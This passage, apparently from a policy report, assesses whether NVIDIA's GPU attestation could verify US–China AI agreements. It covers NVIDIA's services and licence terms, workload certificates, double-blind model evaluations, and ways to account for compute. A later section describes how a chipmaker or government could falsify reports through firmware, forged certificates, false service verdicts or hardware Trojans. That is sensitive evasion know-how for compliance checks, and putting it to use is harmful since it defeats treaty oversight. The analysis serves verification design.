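The H20 and H800 are versions of the Hopper design that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, so they matter most when the United States is checking chips in China. The August 2025 release notes list a minimum VBIOS version for each in single-GPU mode (96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20 and 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800), so the hardware can produce attestation reports. But neither chip appears in the Protected PCIe requirements in those notes or in the 2026 lists for Confidential Containers. Those lists cover only the combinations that NVIDIA has validated for one product, so the chips may still have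 the feature. NVIDIA's support for eight-GPU H20 and H800 servers is therefore unconfirmed, which matters because training a large model requires many GPUs to work together.

Confidential mode also restricts how a host can use its machines. Either all the GPUs in a server are in confidential mode or none are, and in the multi-GPU modes they must all belong to the same virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* rule out splitting one GPU among several users. Confidential mode slows the GPUs only slightly. When NVIDIA ran a large language model on B300 GPUs, the mode reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number and length of the requests. NVIDIA measured a model answering requests, so training could slow by a different amount.

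In October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, an option that lets AI developers protect their models on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means the customer's software runs directly on the server instead of in a virtual machine. NVIDIA says the customer operates and verifies the whole environment, without relying on trust in the company that provides the server.

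Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among these chips, including NVLink. NVIDIA lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing and presents the rack as a single security domain.

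CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA designed the Vera CPU itself and built confidential computing into it. On a Hopper or Blackwell server with an Intel or AMD processor, falsifying both the CPU's report and the GPU's would probably require help from two companies. On a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA's help alone might be enough, because it makes both chips.

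## Which parts of the check depend on services that NVIDIA runs?

A verifier gets the reference values and the certificates' revocation status from NVIDIA over the internet. NVIDIA also offers to do the entire check and return the result.

### The four services

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does the entire check. A user sends it a GPU's report and certificates, and it returns a signed token with the results. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, the service runs in a secure enclave, a protected area of a cloud computer. The enclave makes it harder for others to tamper with the check, but NVIDIA still writes the program inside it. NVIDIA's programming reference page *Get RIM by ID* lists a request for the public keys that anyone can use to check the token's signature.

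The RIM service stores the files of reference values that NVIDIA generates whenever it builds a new driver or VBIOS, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service. Users request a file by name, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 for version 535.104.05 of the driver on a Hopper chip. Anyone could list and download these files in April 2025, according to *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

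The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service reports whether a certificate is still valid. The user sends the certificate's serial number, and the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA signs each response, which is valid for a limited time (24 hours in the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*). The service covers certificates for both the GPUs and the reference files, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*.

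The check relies on NVIDIA's certificate system, NVIDIA Device Identity Services (NDIS). NVIDIA publishes root certificates, public keys and policies on its website, and a verifier can download them once and keep them. For the switch trays in its large rack systems, NVIDIA manages the root key itself, keeps the second-level key at its headquarters and has third-level keys at each manufacturing site to certify new devices. If it handles GPU keys the same way, a rival state would also have to trust the security of those factories.

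### Two ways to run a check

A Chinese verifier checking a GPU in Texas could send the GPU's report to NRAS or use NVIDIA's local verifier, open software that runs on the user's own computer. The table shows who performs each step.

| Step | With NRAS | With the local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the nonce | Verifier | Verifier |
| Produce the report | GPU | GPU |
| Check the signatures and certificate chain | NVIDIA (NRAS) | Verifier |
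| Say whether any certificate is revoked | NVIDIA (OCSP) | NVIDIA (OCSP) |
| Supply the reference files | NVIDIA (RIM) | NVIDIA (RIM) |
| Compare the measurements | NVIDIA (NRAS) | Verifier |
| Issue the result | NVIDIA (NRAS) | Verifier |

A verifier that uses NRAS does little more than choose the nonce and check NVIDIA's signature on the token. The local verifier does the comparison itself, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that it still calls the RIM and OCSP services. For each GPU, it needs the two reference files and the revocation status of three certificate chains, one for the GPU and one for each file.

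NVIDIA recommends NRAS, as the title of its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows. This is good advice for a bank, because an attacker who broke into the bank's computers could alter a verifier running there. A state that worries mainly about NVIDIA should prefer the local verifier, because the state's engineers can read the code and see every value it compares.

### What NVIDIA could do without touching the chip

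NVIDIA could refuse to serve a particular verifier. It announced that users of its attestation services would need an API key (a password for software) from 15 August 2025. Users get the key through an NVIDIA account, and NVIDIA slows down requests made without a key. NVIDIA can therefore link requests to an account and cut that account off. Even the local verifier can't complete its normal check without reference files or revocation data.

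NVIDIA could also revoke a GPU's certificate. The GPU would still run the same firmware and produce the same measurements, but verifiers would reject its reports. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that affected users stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement.

Revoking the certificate behind a reference file would have a much wider effect, because every GPU with that driver or VBIOS version would fail the check. NVIDIA can also place such a certificate on hold. Its Python tools then reject the file unless the user changes a setting, according to the tools' instructions, as reproduced by the software directory Socket.

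NVIDIA's power to revoke certificates matters most when the chips are in China and the United States is checking them. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of a whole data centre, the host could no longer use these reports to prove compliance, even if it had done nothing wrong. The failed checks would not be evidence of a violation, though a hostile government might present them that way.

If NVIDIA removed a value from a reference file, GPUs that used to pass would fail, and if it added one, firmware or settings that used to fail would pass. A verifier that kept the old file could detect the change by comparing it with the new one, but a verifier that relied on NRAS would receive only the new result.

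NVIDIA also learns who is checking which chip, and when. It collects IP addresses, which can reveal who sent a request, and information that uniquely identifies the GPU. NVIDIA says it will delete this data once it no longer needs it for the service, for security or for fixing problems. If Chinese inspectors checked fifty GPUs in one hall in Texas, NVIDIA could work out which fifty they had chosen. If the US government obtained that information, it could learn which parts of a data centre the inspectors usually ignored.

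The local verifier reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. With saved reference files, it no longer has to reveal which versions it is checking, but its OCSP requests still contain serial numbers. It could hide which chips it is checking by sending requests for every registered chip every day.

### The licence terms

NVIDIA's confidential computing terms (NVIDIA, 2026) require a paid licence for commercial use of these services. The customer must keep records of its use for at least three years after the subscription ends and let NVIDIA or an independent auditor inspect them. A Chinese verification agency that signed the standard contract would therefore have to open its usage records to NVIDIA, the American company whose chips it was checking.

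NVIDIA's general software licence gives narrow warranties (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA promises that a paid product will substantially match its documentation for 30 days and that, to NVIDIA's knowledge, the product contains no malicious code that would make it unusable. The second promise would cover a hidden off switch that NVIDIA knew about, but not a hidden function that leaked data. NVIDIA provides everything else "as-is" and limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as fraud. A state that alleged fraud would normally have to sue in California, under US and Delaware law.

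NVIDIA can end the contract with written notice if it reasonably judges that the law requires this. A new US export rule could therefore end a Chinese verifier's access without NVIDIA breaching the contract. In accordance with US trade law, the licence also forbids customers to export the technology to known military or military-intelligence users, so a verification body within the Chinese armed forces might never qualify for access.

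Free users have even less assurance of continued access. NVIDIA (2025) limits its free research tier to internal testing, development and research. The Cloud Agreement that governs this tier allows NVIDIA to suspend free services at any time and for any reason (NVIDIA, 2025). Customers also need NVIDIA's written approval before they disclose the results of security tests.

For paying customers, NVIDIA (2025) sets a target of 99 per cent availability for the service each month, which allows about seven hours of interruption in a 30-day month. It doesn't count interruptions of less than 15 minutes, maintenance or deliberate suspensions that the contract permits. If NVIDIA misses the target, the customer's only remedy is extra subscription time. The target measures whether the service responds, so a wrong verdict would not count as a failure.

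These terms are fairly ordinary for commercial software, and governments could negotiate a special contract for a treaty. The contract could set longer notice periods, remove the audits and guarantee access for both states' inspectors. But NVIDIA would still be subject to US law, so the contract would protect a rival state only as long as the US government allowed NVIDIA to honour it.

### What a verifier can do alone

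A verifier can already do most of the check on its own computers. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to nvattest, its command-line program, nvattest accepts reports saved as files and lets users apply their own acceptance rules. The host in Texas could therefore save the report to a file and send it to Beijing, where Chinese engineers would run the check.

The verifier can also keep its own copies of the reference files. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* explains how to download them by hand, and its *Configuration Guide* shows how to set the software to read them from a local folder. The copies still carry NVIDIA's signatures, so nobody who stores them can change a value without being detected. Two states that had approved the same firmware version could each keep the files and compare their hashes.

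Saved files have a time limit because their certificates expire. In Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the VBIOS file's certificate expires in October 2027 and the driver file's in December 2027. If an agreement kept the same version in use past those dates, NVIDIA would have to sign the files again, or both states would have to accept expired certificates.

The root certificate is easier to secure. NVIDIA includes it with its verification software, and a state can "pin" it by accepting only chains that end in that exact certificate. This keeps out false roots, although NVIDIA still controls the real one. Inspectors could obtain copies of the certificate in several countries and compare their fingerprints before the first check. NVIDIA publishes these fingerprints for some products, including the switch trays covered by its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*.

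Checking for revoked certificates is the hardest part to do alone, because the information must be recent. The local verifier can store OCSP responses, but NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* specifies that the verifier keeps each one only while it is valid. With the 24-hour validity period in NVIDIA's example, a verifier would need new responses every day. The software can also put a nonce in each OCSP request to recognise old responses.

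### Air-gapped sites and old data

This can make attestation fail at air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. One user couldn't attest an H200 at such a site, even with the local verifier, because the OCSP request timed out. The owner may have good reasons for the isolation, especially if the site holds valuable AI models or secret government work.

NVIDIA now offers a product called Trust Outpost for these sites. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that the product stores RIM and OCSP data on the customer's premises and that customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Subscribers can download its source code as well as the finished program, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*. A state could therefore inspect the code, but someone would still have to bring in new data from NVIDIA.

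A verifier that relies on stored data may miss a recent revocation. Suppose it stores a "good" response for a GPU at 11:00 on Monday, valid for 24 hours. At noon, NVIDIA discovers that someone has stolen the GPU's secret keys and revokes the certificate. The verifier can keep accepting forged reports from the thief until 11:00 on Tuesday. If it ignored the expiry time and updated its data once a month, it could accept them for almost a month.

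A dishonest host could also delay the updates on purpose. Because of this risk, a user of NVIDIA's tools asked the company in *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS* how often to refresh stored data and who should control the updates. For a treaty, the verifier should control its own copy, because a host whose keys have been stolen or deliberately extracted has a motive to keep an old "good" response.

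Fresh data also give NVIDIA more power, because a new response can contain an unjustified revocation. A Chinese host might therefore want the American verifier to use older data, while the verifier would want the latest. When China checks chips in Texas, fresh data protect it only against stolen keys that NVIDIA knows about and chooses to revoke. They give little protection if NVIDIA or the US government is helping the host.

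### Verifiers from other companies

Other companies' verifiers mostly pass the GPU check on to NVIDIA. Intel's service normally sends it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) and returns no result if NRAS is unavailable. Intel also offers a local verifier that does the comparison without NRAS. This removes one point of failure, but it still gets its reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA.

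Open-source alternatives can also depend on NVIDIA's services. Trustee, a program that checks machines before giving them secrets, uses NRAS by default, according to NVIDIA's instructions. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces another open tool, which collects evidence from the GPU and sends it to NRAS. The company, which sells private AI services, says the tool helps developers guard against threats such as insiders and nation-states. But the tool would be much less useful against a state that could influence NVIDIA.

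A rival state such as China could write its own verifier and avoid NRAS, because the report format and the local verifier's code are public. But it would still have to rely on NVIDIA to certify which chips are genuine, because the GPU's certificate chain ends at NVIDIA's root. NVIDIA (2026) also states that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the external root-of-trust chips on its boards.

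## If NVIDIA is honest, does a report say what an agreement needs to know?

If a rival state could trust NVIDIA completely and the chips had no flaws, every report that passed the check would be true. But the reports describe firmware, and agreements on AI are mostly about what people do with the chips.

An agreement might require evidence for any of the claims in this table. A GPU's report and certificates cover only a small part of each claim.

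| Claim | What the GPU provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are at the declared site | The chip's identity | Its location |
| A training run stayed under a limit | Nothing about work done | A protected count of operations |
| This model came from this code and data | Firmware and settings at start-up | Fingerprints of the model, code and data |
| This model got this score on this test | Firmware and settings at start-up | Fingerprints of the model and test, and the score |
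| The chips did nothing else | The state of the chips that reported | A record of every chip for the whole period |

In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether attestation could identify the program or model running on a GPU at a given time. It can't in the current report format. Two GPUs could produce identical reports while one trains a forbidden model and the other forecasts the weather.

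### Location and the amount of computing

Location is probably the easiest gap to fill. A verifier could send the chip a random number from a server in a known place and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds is at most $150t$ kilometres from the server. If a server in Dallas received the reply after four milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 kilometres and could not be in China. The host could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer.

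Ansari rates this method as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible within two to four years.

Counting operations is harder. According to Ansari, the H100 has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined opponent. An honest NVIDIA could still write firmware that reads the counters and signs the totals. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips.

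### Adding the workload

The confidential virtual machine is a natural place to measure a chip's workload, meaning the job it runs. If two states agreed on a measuring program and the host put it in the virtual machine, the CPU's report could show that the program was there. The program could then record details of the workload that the GPU's report leaves out.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, built with an Intel processor and an H100. Suppose a host wants to prove that it obtained model B by training model A further on dataset D.

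1. The program in the virtual machine loads the training code, model A and the data, and hashes them.
2. It runs the training on the CPU and GPU, and collects the GPU's attestation evidence.
3. It hashes model B.
4. It puts all these measurements into the CPU's report, and the CPU's security system signs them.

In simplified form, the signed record is

$$\text{Sign}\big(v,\; h(\text{code}),\; h(A),\; h(D),\; h(B),\; g\big)$$

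where $v$ is the measurement of the virtual machine, $h$ is a hash function and $g$ is the GPU's evidence. Each part depends on the others. The verifier can believe the hashes because $v$ matches the agreed program, and can believe that the GPU was in an approved state because of $g$.

Large datasets complicate the first step. One well-known collection of training text is over 800 gigabytes, too big for many machines' memory, so the program reads records from a disk in random order as it needs them. The host controls the disk, so it could supply a harmless dataset for hashing and a different one for training. The program therefore has to hash each record as it trains on it, but an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change with the order of the records.

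PAL\*M solves this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. A simple version adds up the hashes of the records $d_1, \dots, d_n$:

$$H(D) = h(d_1) + h(d_2) + \dots + h(d_n) \pmod N$$

Here $N$ is a large fixed number. If the host replaced one record, the total would almost certainly change. For common operations, the whole system added less than 11 per cent to the running time.

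A matching hash shows that the host used a particular dataset, but not what the dataset contains. If an agreement banned training on certain biological data, a Chinese verifier with only $h(D)$ couldn't tell whether an American company had complied. The agreed program would have to search the data inside the virtual machine and sign the result. It could also calculate the number of operations in that run from the model's design and the amount of data, so the verifier wouldn't need a counter on the chip.

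### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues call a signed record of this kind a workload certificate. PAL\*M, a limited version that has already been built and published, certifies a job that the host chooses to run through it. Baker and colleagues want the system software on every chip to produce certificates for whatever the host runs.

When loading a job, the host would declare whether the job was to train a model or to use one to answer requests. It would also declare which parts of memory would hold the data and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The system software would then compare the declaration with what the chips did, or sign a log so that the verifier could compare them later.

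A dishonest host could declare a harmless job and hide the weights of a forbidden model in that job's output, so checking what enters and leaves the data centre isn't enough. The software would also have to look for signs of training inside the cluster. For example, chips that train a model together repeatedly combine their results in a characteristic exchange that involves the weights. Baker and colleagues list reliably identifying disguised code, models and data as an unsolved research problem.

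PAL\*M largely avoids this problem because the measuring program carries out the training itself and can identify each file. But the host must then use a program that the other state has studied. An American AI company might be reluctant to do this, because its training code is among its most valuable secrets.

### Confidential evaluations

Testing a finished model is a smaller job than training one, and several organisations have tried it on NVIDIA chips. The AI company wants to keep its model secret from the evaluator, who wants to keep the test questions secret from the company. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

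A researcher wrote the test using made-up stand-ins for the model and the questions. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and attestation services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the machine. Each side then sent its material over an encrypted link, the machine ran the test, and only the researcher received the results. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

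The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the central milestone of two organisations protecting their actual secrets this way.

Google and its partners announced that milestone in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 with questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. The evaluators could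 not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions.

The design also lets each side black out parts of its program if a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine. This might answer some of an AI company's objections to showing its training code to another state. But Google couldn't fully meet the condition, because rewriting Gemini's software with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted the set-up knowing this.

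A state might be less accommodating, especially about Google's part in the check. To know what a measurement stands for, a verifier should be able to build the software from its source code and get the same hash. Google publishes the source of the operating system it used, but each build needs a private signing key, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly. Trask and colleagues also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, even though Google owned the model and supplied the computers being checked. The researchers plan to revisit these weaknesses.

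The evaluator also needs to know that the company uses the same model it submitted for testing. Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the weights and the code that runs them, once during the test and again when the company deploys the model. They rate this as moderately feasible within one to four years and describe the technology as very close to ready. But developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a tiny, harmless change produces a new hash. A signed history of changes could help the evaluator decide whether the new version needs another test.

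NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research by the US government and OpenMined on testing models when national security or trade secrets require confidentiality. These methods could show that a particular model passed a particular test, but they can't show that the company has no stronger model on other chips.

### Why it is harder to prove that nothing else ran

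A host needs a certificate for a job to prove that the job took place, but it has to account for all its chips all the time to prove that no forbidden job did. Confidential mode is optional, so a host can leave it off and use a GPU for ordinary work without producing an attestation report. The verifier can't tell from a missing report whether the chip is idle, broken, serving customers or training a forbidden model.

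Suppose an agreement bans training runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more. This was the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note, although the government has since revoked the order. An American company has 100,000 GPUs, and each can sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in training. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the smallest forbidden run would take

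$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million GPU-days}$$

The company provides convincing workload certificates for 90,000 of its GPUs, covering every hour of the year, but says nothing about the other 10,000. Those 10,000 could finish the forbidden run in about 289 days. The table shows how the result changes with the number of GPUs left out and the size of the run. The smaller run size, $10^{25}$ operations, is the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

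| GPUs left out | Time for $10^{26}$ operations | Time for $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days |

The first row applies if the company provides only NVIDIA's GPU reports. Those reports would show that 90,000 GPUs had started with approved firmware, but any of them could still be working on the forbidden run.

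Instead of hiding chips, the company could hide the hours they spend on the forbidden run. If all 100,000 GPUs worked on it for 1.9 hours a day, they would finish it within a year, ignoring the time lost in switching between jobs. Each GPU could produce a perfect report every morning and evening, but neither report would show whether the host had restarted the GPU in a different mode in between.

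### Accounting for every chip

Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to stop a host from leaving out certificates:

- The chip counts its certificates in storage that the host can't alter. If the count is 50 and the host hands over 49, the verifier knows that one is missing.
- The chip keeps its certificates in memory that loses its contents without power. The verifier gives it a password at start-up and later asks for it back, which a chip that has restarted can no longer supply.
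- Each certificate records how much computing time the job took. The verifier adds up these times and compares the total with what the host's chips could have supplied.
- The chip sends its certificates to the verifier and loses some of its functions if it receives no confirmation. This is called offline licensing.

Adding up the computing time requires nearly complete records. In a year, 100,000 GPUs supply 36.5 million GPU-days, and a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs 7.9 per cent of them. The host would therefore have to account for more than 92 per cent of its computing time to rule out one such run, or more than 99 per cent for a run of $10^{25}$. Time when chips were idle or broken counts as unaccounted for unless the host can prove it.

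A host could also connect chips that produce certificates to chips that don't, and the second group could then take part in a job without recording it. To prevent this, each chip could check that its neighbours are running the required software and list them in its certificate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could help verify which chips are working together. NVIDIA's multi-GPU modes cover only part of this problem, since a server holds eight GPUs and the largest training runs use many thousands.

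All this accounting depends on knowing how many chips the host has. If it had another 10,000 GPUs in an undeclared building, perfect records from the 100,000 declared GPUs would not reveal them. An honest NVIDIA could say how many GPUs it had certified, but it might not know where they went after resale. The verifier would need a register of chips, kept accurate by inspections.

Offline licensing could deal with undeclared chips more directly, because a chip that never contacted the verifier would become much less useful. It would also let the verifier disable the host's chips, which is one of a Chinese host's main fears. Baker and colleagues mention a milder version in which the host issues the licences itself from a few designated chips. The verifier monitors those chips but can't veto the licences.

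NVIDIA's current reports don't include any of these records. The company would have to write firmware that keeps them in every mode and stop the host from reverting to a signed version that doesn't. Baker and colleagues expect that firmware updates could make such protections permanent, but they note that attackers have found ways around other manufacturers' earlier attempts.

### How close the technology is

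Published assessments of attestation differ partly because they use different standards. In April 2026, Ansari rated ordinary commercial attestation as near-term but placed workload attestation in the research and development category, which is for ideas without working prototypes. Yet PAL\*M had produced a prototype on an H100 three months earlier. Ansari's rating makes more sense if it refers to systems that could withstand a hostile state and cover a whole training cluster, which PAL\*M does not attempt.

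Ansari also objects that confidential computing doesn't support several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's multi-GPU modes now provide that support within a single server, but the objection still applies to clusters of thousands of GPUs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that protected hardware can already support the governance of smaller models but not yet of the largest systems.

Baker and colleagues were more pessimistic in July 2025. They thought the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, and warned that fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips. Much of their pessimism is about attacks on the hardware, so it matters less if the chips are secure. Their worries about disguised workloads would remain even if the chips were perfect and NVIDIA were honest.

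Scher and Thiergart likewise find it easier to authenticate a test than to rule out a large training run, which they call difficult overall. An agreement that required companies to test particular models could therefore start using attestation fairly soon, at least for models that fit on one server. Verifiers checking a cap on training runs, like the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, would also need the register of chips and nearly complete records of how the chips were used.

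## Could NVIDIA, or the US government through it, make a report false?

A complete register of chips would be of little use if NVIDIA could falsify the reports behind it. NVIDIA could sign different firmware and list it as correct, hide a function in approved firmware, certify something that isn't a genuine GPU, issue a false verdict through NRAS, or alter the chip itself. It might do so by choice or under pressure from the US government. Governments can legally press a company, for example through court orders that it is forbidden to disclose or control over its export licences.

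Today's reports don't describe the work a chip has done, so a host would gain little from falsifying one. That would change if an agreement relied on the firmware to keep records. For example, NVIDIA could write firmware that counts a chip's arithmetic operations and signs the total, and the United States and China could use these totals to enforce a cap on training runs. An American company that wanted to exceed the cap would then need its chips to report low totals.

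### Different firmware, listed as correct

NVIDIA could write a version of the firmware that counts only every second operation. It would sign the firmware so that chips would run it, add the firmware's hash to the reference values, and sign those too. NVIDIA already signs files and updates reference values this way whenever it releases a driver. It would need only the cooperation of the people who write the firmware and control the signing keys, and of a host willing to install it.

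A verifier with its own copy of the earlier reference files would notice a new hash. If both states had approved a single version, any other hash would break the rules, even if NVIDIA's files allowed it. But if hosts could install NVIDIA's regular updates, every update would add new hashes, and the false version would look like another update.

NVIDIA has already had to explain some unexpected hashes. It repaired certain Hopper GPUs with faulty memory by programming fuses to switch off the faulty parts permanently. This changed the GPUs' measurements, so attestation could fail with some driver versions. NVIDIA told customers in an advisory that these failures were not a security vulnerability. This is very likely true, and a bank could accept it without much worry. But a Chinese verifier would have had only NVIDIA's word for it, and NVIDIA could offer a similar explanation for a malicious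 change.

False firmware might also be able to report the old, approved hash instead of its own, because part of the GSP's firmware signs the report, according to the NVIDIA engineer on the company's forum. The attestation key makes this harder, because changing the measured firmware produces a new key and certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes shared hardware standards, describes a similar effect for device identity keys. A verifier who had saved the GPU's attestation certificate would see a new key beside unchanged hashes, which firmware that reports its hashes correctly should not produce.

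This protection may have a gap. Gu and colleagues write that "specific firmware measurements" go into the key, but they don't list them. They place this step just after the chip loads the GSP-FMC, the small loader that starts the GSP's main program. If the key depends only on the loader, NVIDIA could change the main program without changing the key. The verifier would then depend on the hash in the report, and could trust that hash only if the changed program could not alter it.

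### Approved firmware with a hidden function

A match with a reference value shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but not what it does. The value is a hash that NVIDIA calculates from the finished file, including any hidden function. If NVIDIA released firmware that undercounts operations, a chip running it would pass the check.

To falsify reports, NVIDIA would have to build the function into a regular release. The firmware could count correctly until the host sent an unusual command, so ordinary tests would not detect the function. Saved hashes and certificates would not reveal it either, because the verifier would have recorded the same firmware from the first day and would see no later change.

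The verifier would have to find the function in the code or catch the chip miscounting. Reading the code may be difficult even for someone who has the file. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that NVIDIA encrypted the firmware of its earlier T4 GPU so that attackers could not easily search it for weaknesses. Such encryption would obstruct a treaty inspector just as much.

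A deliberate flaw would be harder to prove than a complete hidden function. NVIDIA could leave in a small programming error that let anyone who knew about it reset the counter. Engineers often make such errors by accident, so if Chinese researchers found this one, NVIDIA could call it a mistake and release a fix, and few people could show otherwise.

### A certificate for something that is not a GPU

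The signature on a report proves that someone used a key that NVIDIA had certified, directly or through the device's identity key, but it doesn't prove that the report came from a real NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA could create a key pair on an ordinary computer and sign a device certificate for it. A program on that computer could then answer any nonce with a report that passes verification. The host could direct the inspectors' requests to this program while the real GPU ran with confidential mode off and produced no reports.

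NVIDIA's verification software would accept the certificate. According to NVIDIA's list of results, the software checks that the chain belongs to NVIDIA's certificate system and that nobody has revoked any part of it, and both would be true. The results also include the hardware model and a device identifier, but a forger with a certified key could presumably supply plausible values for these.

A verifier who had recorded the certificate of every declared GPU would notice an unfamiliar one. NVIDIA could more easily pass off false certificates for new hardware, because the verifier would have no earlier record to compare them with. An American company could declare 10,000 new GPUs, hand over 10,000 false certificates and use the real chips for other work. The verifier's records would be wrong from the start, unless inspectors had confirmed that each certificate came from a physical chip.

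### Could NVIDIA have kept copies of the keys?

If NVIDIA had a copy of a real GPU's private key, it could forge reports that came with the certificate the verifier already had, without needing a new one. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the public half of each H100's device identity key but destroys "all copies" of the private half during manufacture.

This wording suggests that the private key exists outside the chip for a time. If the chip generated the key internally and never released it, there would be no copies to destroy. Nertney does not explain which equipment generates the key, who can use that equipment, or whether anyone outside the company watches the destruction. Even with a full description, a rival state could not confirm that no hidden copy remains.

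A forger with the device identity key could certify a new attestation key, but a verifier who had saved the GPU's usual attestation certificate would notice the change. A forger who also had the chip's other fused secret, and knew the firmware measurements and how the attestation key is calculated, could calculate the usual key on another computer instead. Saved hashes and certificates would then not reveal the forgery, because the forged report could match the real GPU's in every detail.

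There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has kept any of these keys. It has good reason not to, since a secret store of them would be an attractive target for thieves.

### A false verdict from NRAS

Falsifying a verdict would take the least work, because NVIDIA would only have to change its own online service, NRAS, and not the chips or their firmware. NRAS could approve a few selected GPUs regardless of what their reports contained and check all other GPUs correctly.

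A verifier could detect this fairly easily, but only if it kept the original reports as well as the verdicts. The GPU has signed the report, so the verifier can check it with the local verifier software and compare the result with NRAS's verdict. If NRAS had approved a hash that the reference files did not allow, the verifier would have two contradictory signed documents to show other governments.

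Sending the same report to NRAS again is a poor test, because the second request could fail just for repeating the nonce. In the design that Nertney describes, the service stores a GPU's nonce for 24 hours, and the same server rejects any repeat.

### Altered silicon

NVIDIA could also build the deception into the chip as a hardware Trojan, a malicious hidden circuit. For example, the circuit could hash the approved firmware and then run a different file. The measurements, keys and signatures all depend on the silicon, so the report would look correct and saved records would show nothing unusual.

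This would take much longer than the other methods. NVIDIA would have to change the design before manufacture, and the factory would have to build it, though its staff need not know what the extra circuit was for. Chips of one model normally share a design, so the Trojan would go into all of them unless NVIDIA ordered a special batch. A government that decided to cheat after signing an agreement would have to wait for new chips.

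Inspectors could look for a Trojan by removing a chip's layers and scanning them, a method Baker and colleagues describe. The process destroys the chip, and modern chips have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. Inspectors would also need the design files, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an open research problem.

### The 2022 theft

Thieves could use some of these methods too if they stole the right keys from NVIDIA. In February 2022 an extortion group called LAPSUS$ announced that it had broken into the company's systems. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the group claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, including hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware and "everything about Falcon", a security technology inside NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA confirmed only that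 the hackers had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* reported that the leaked data included references to Blackwell, a generation NVIDIA had not yet released.

The group published about 20 gigabytes of data, including two code-signing certificates that let outsiders sign Windows software in NVIDIA's name. Windows normally refuses to install a driver without a trusted signature. Criminals soon used one of the certificates to sign password-stealing tools and other malware.

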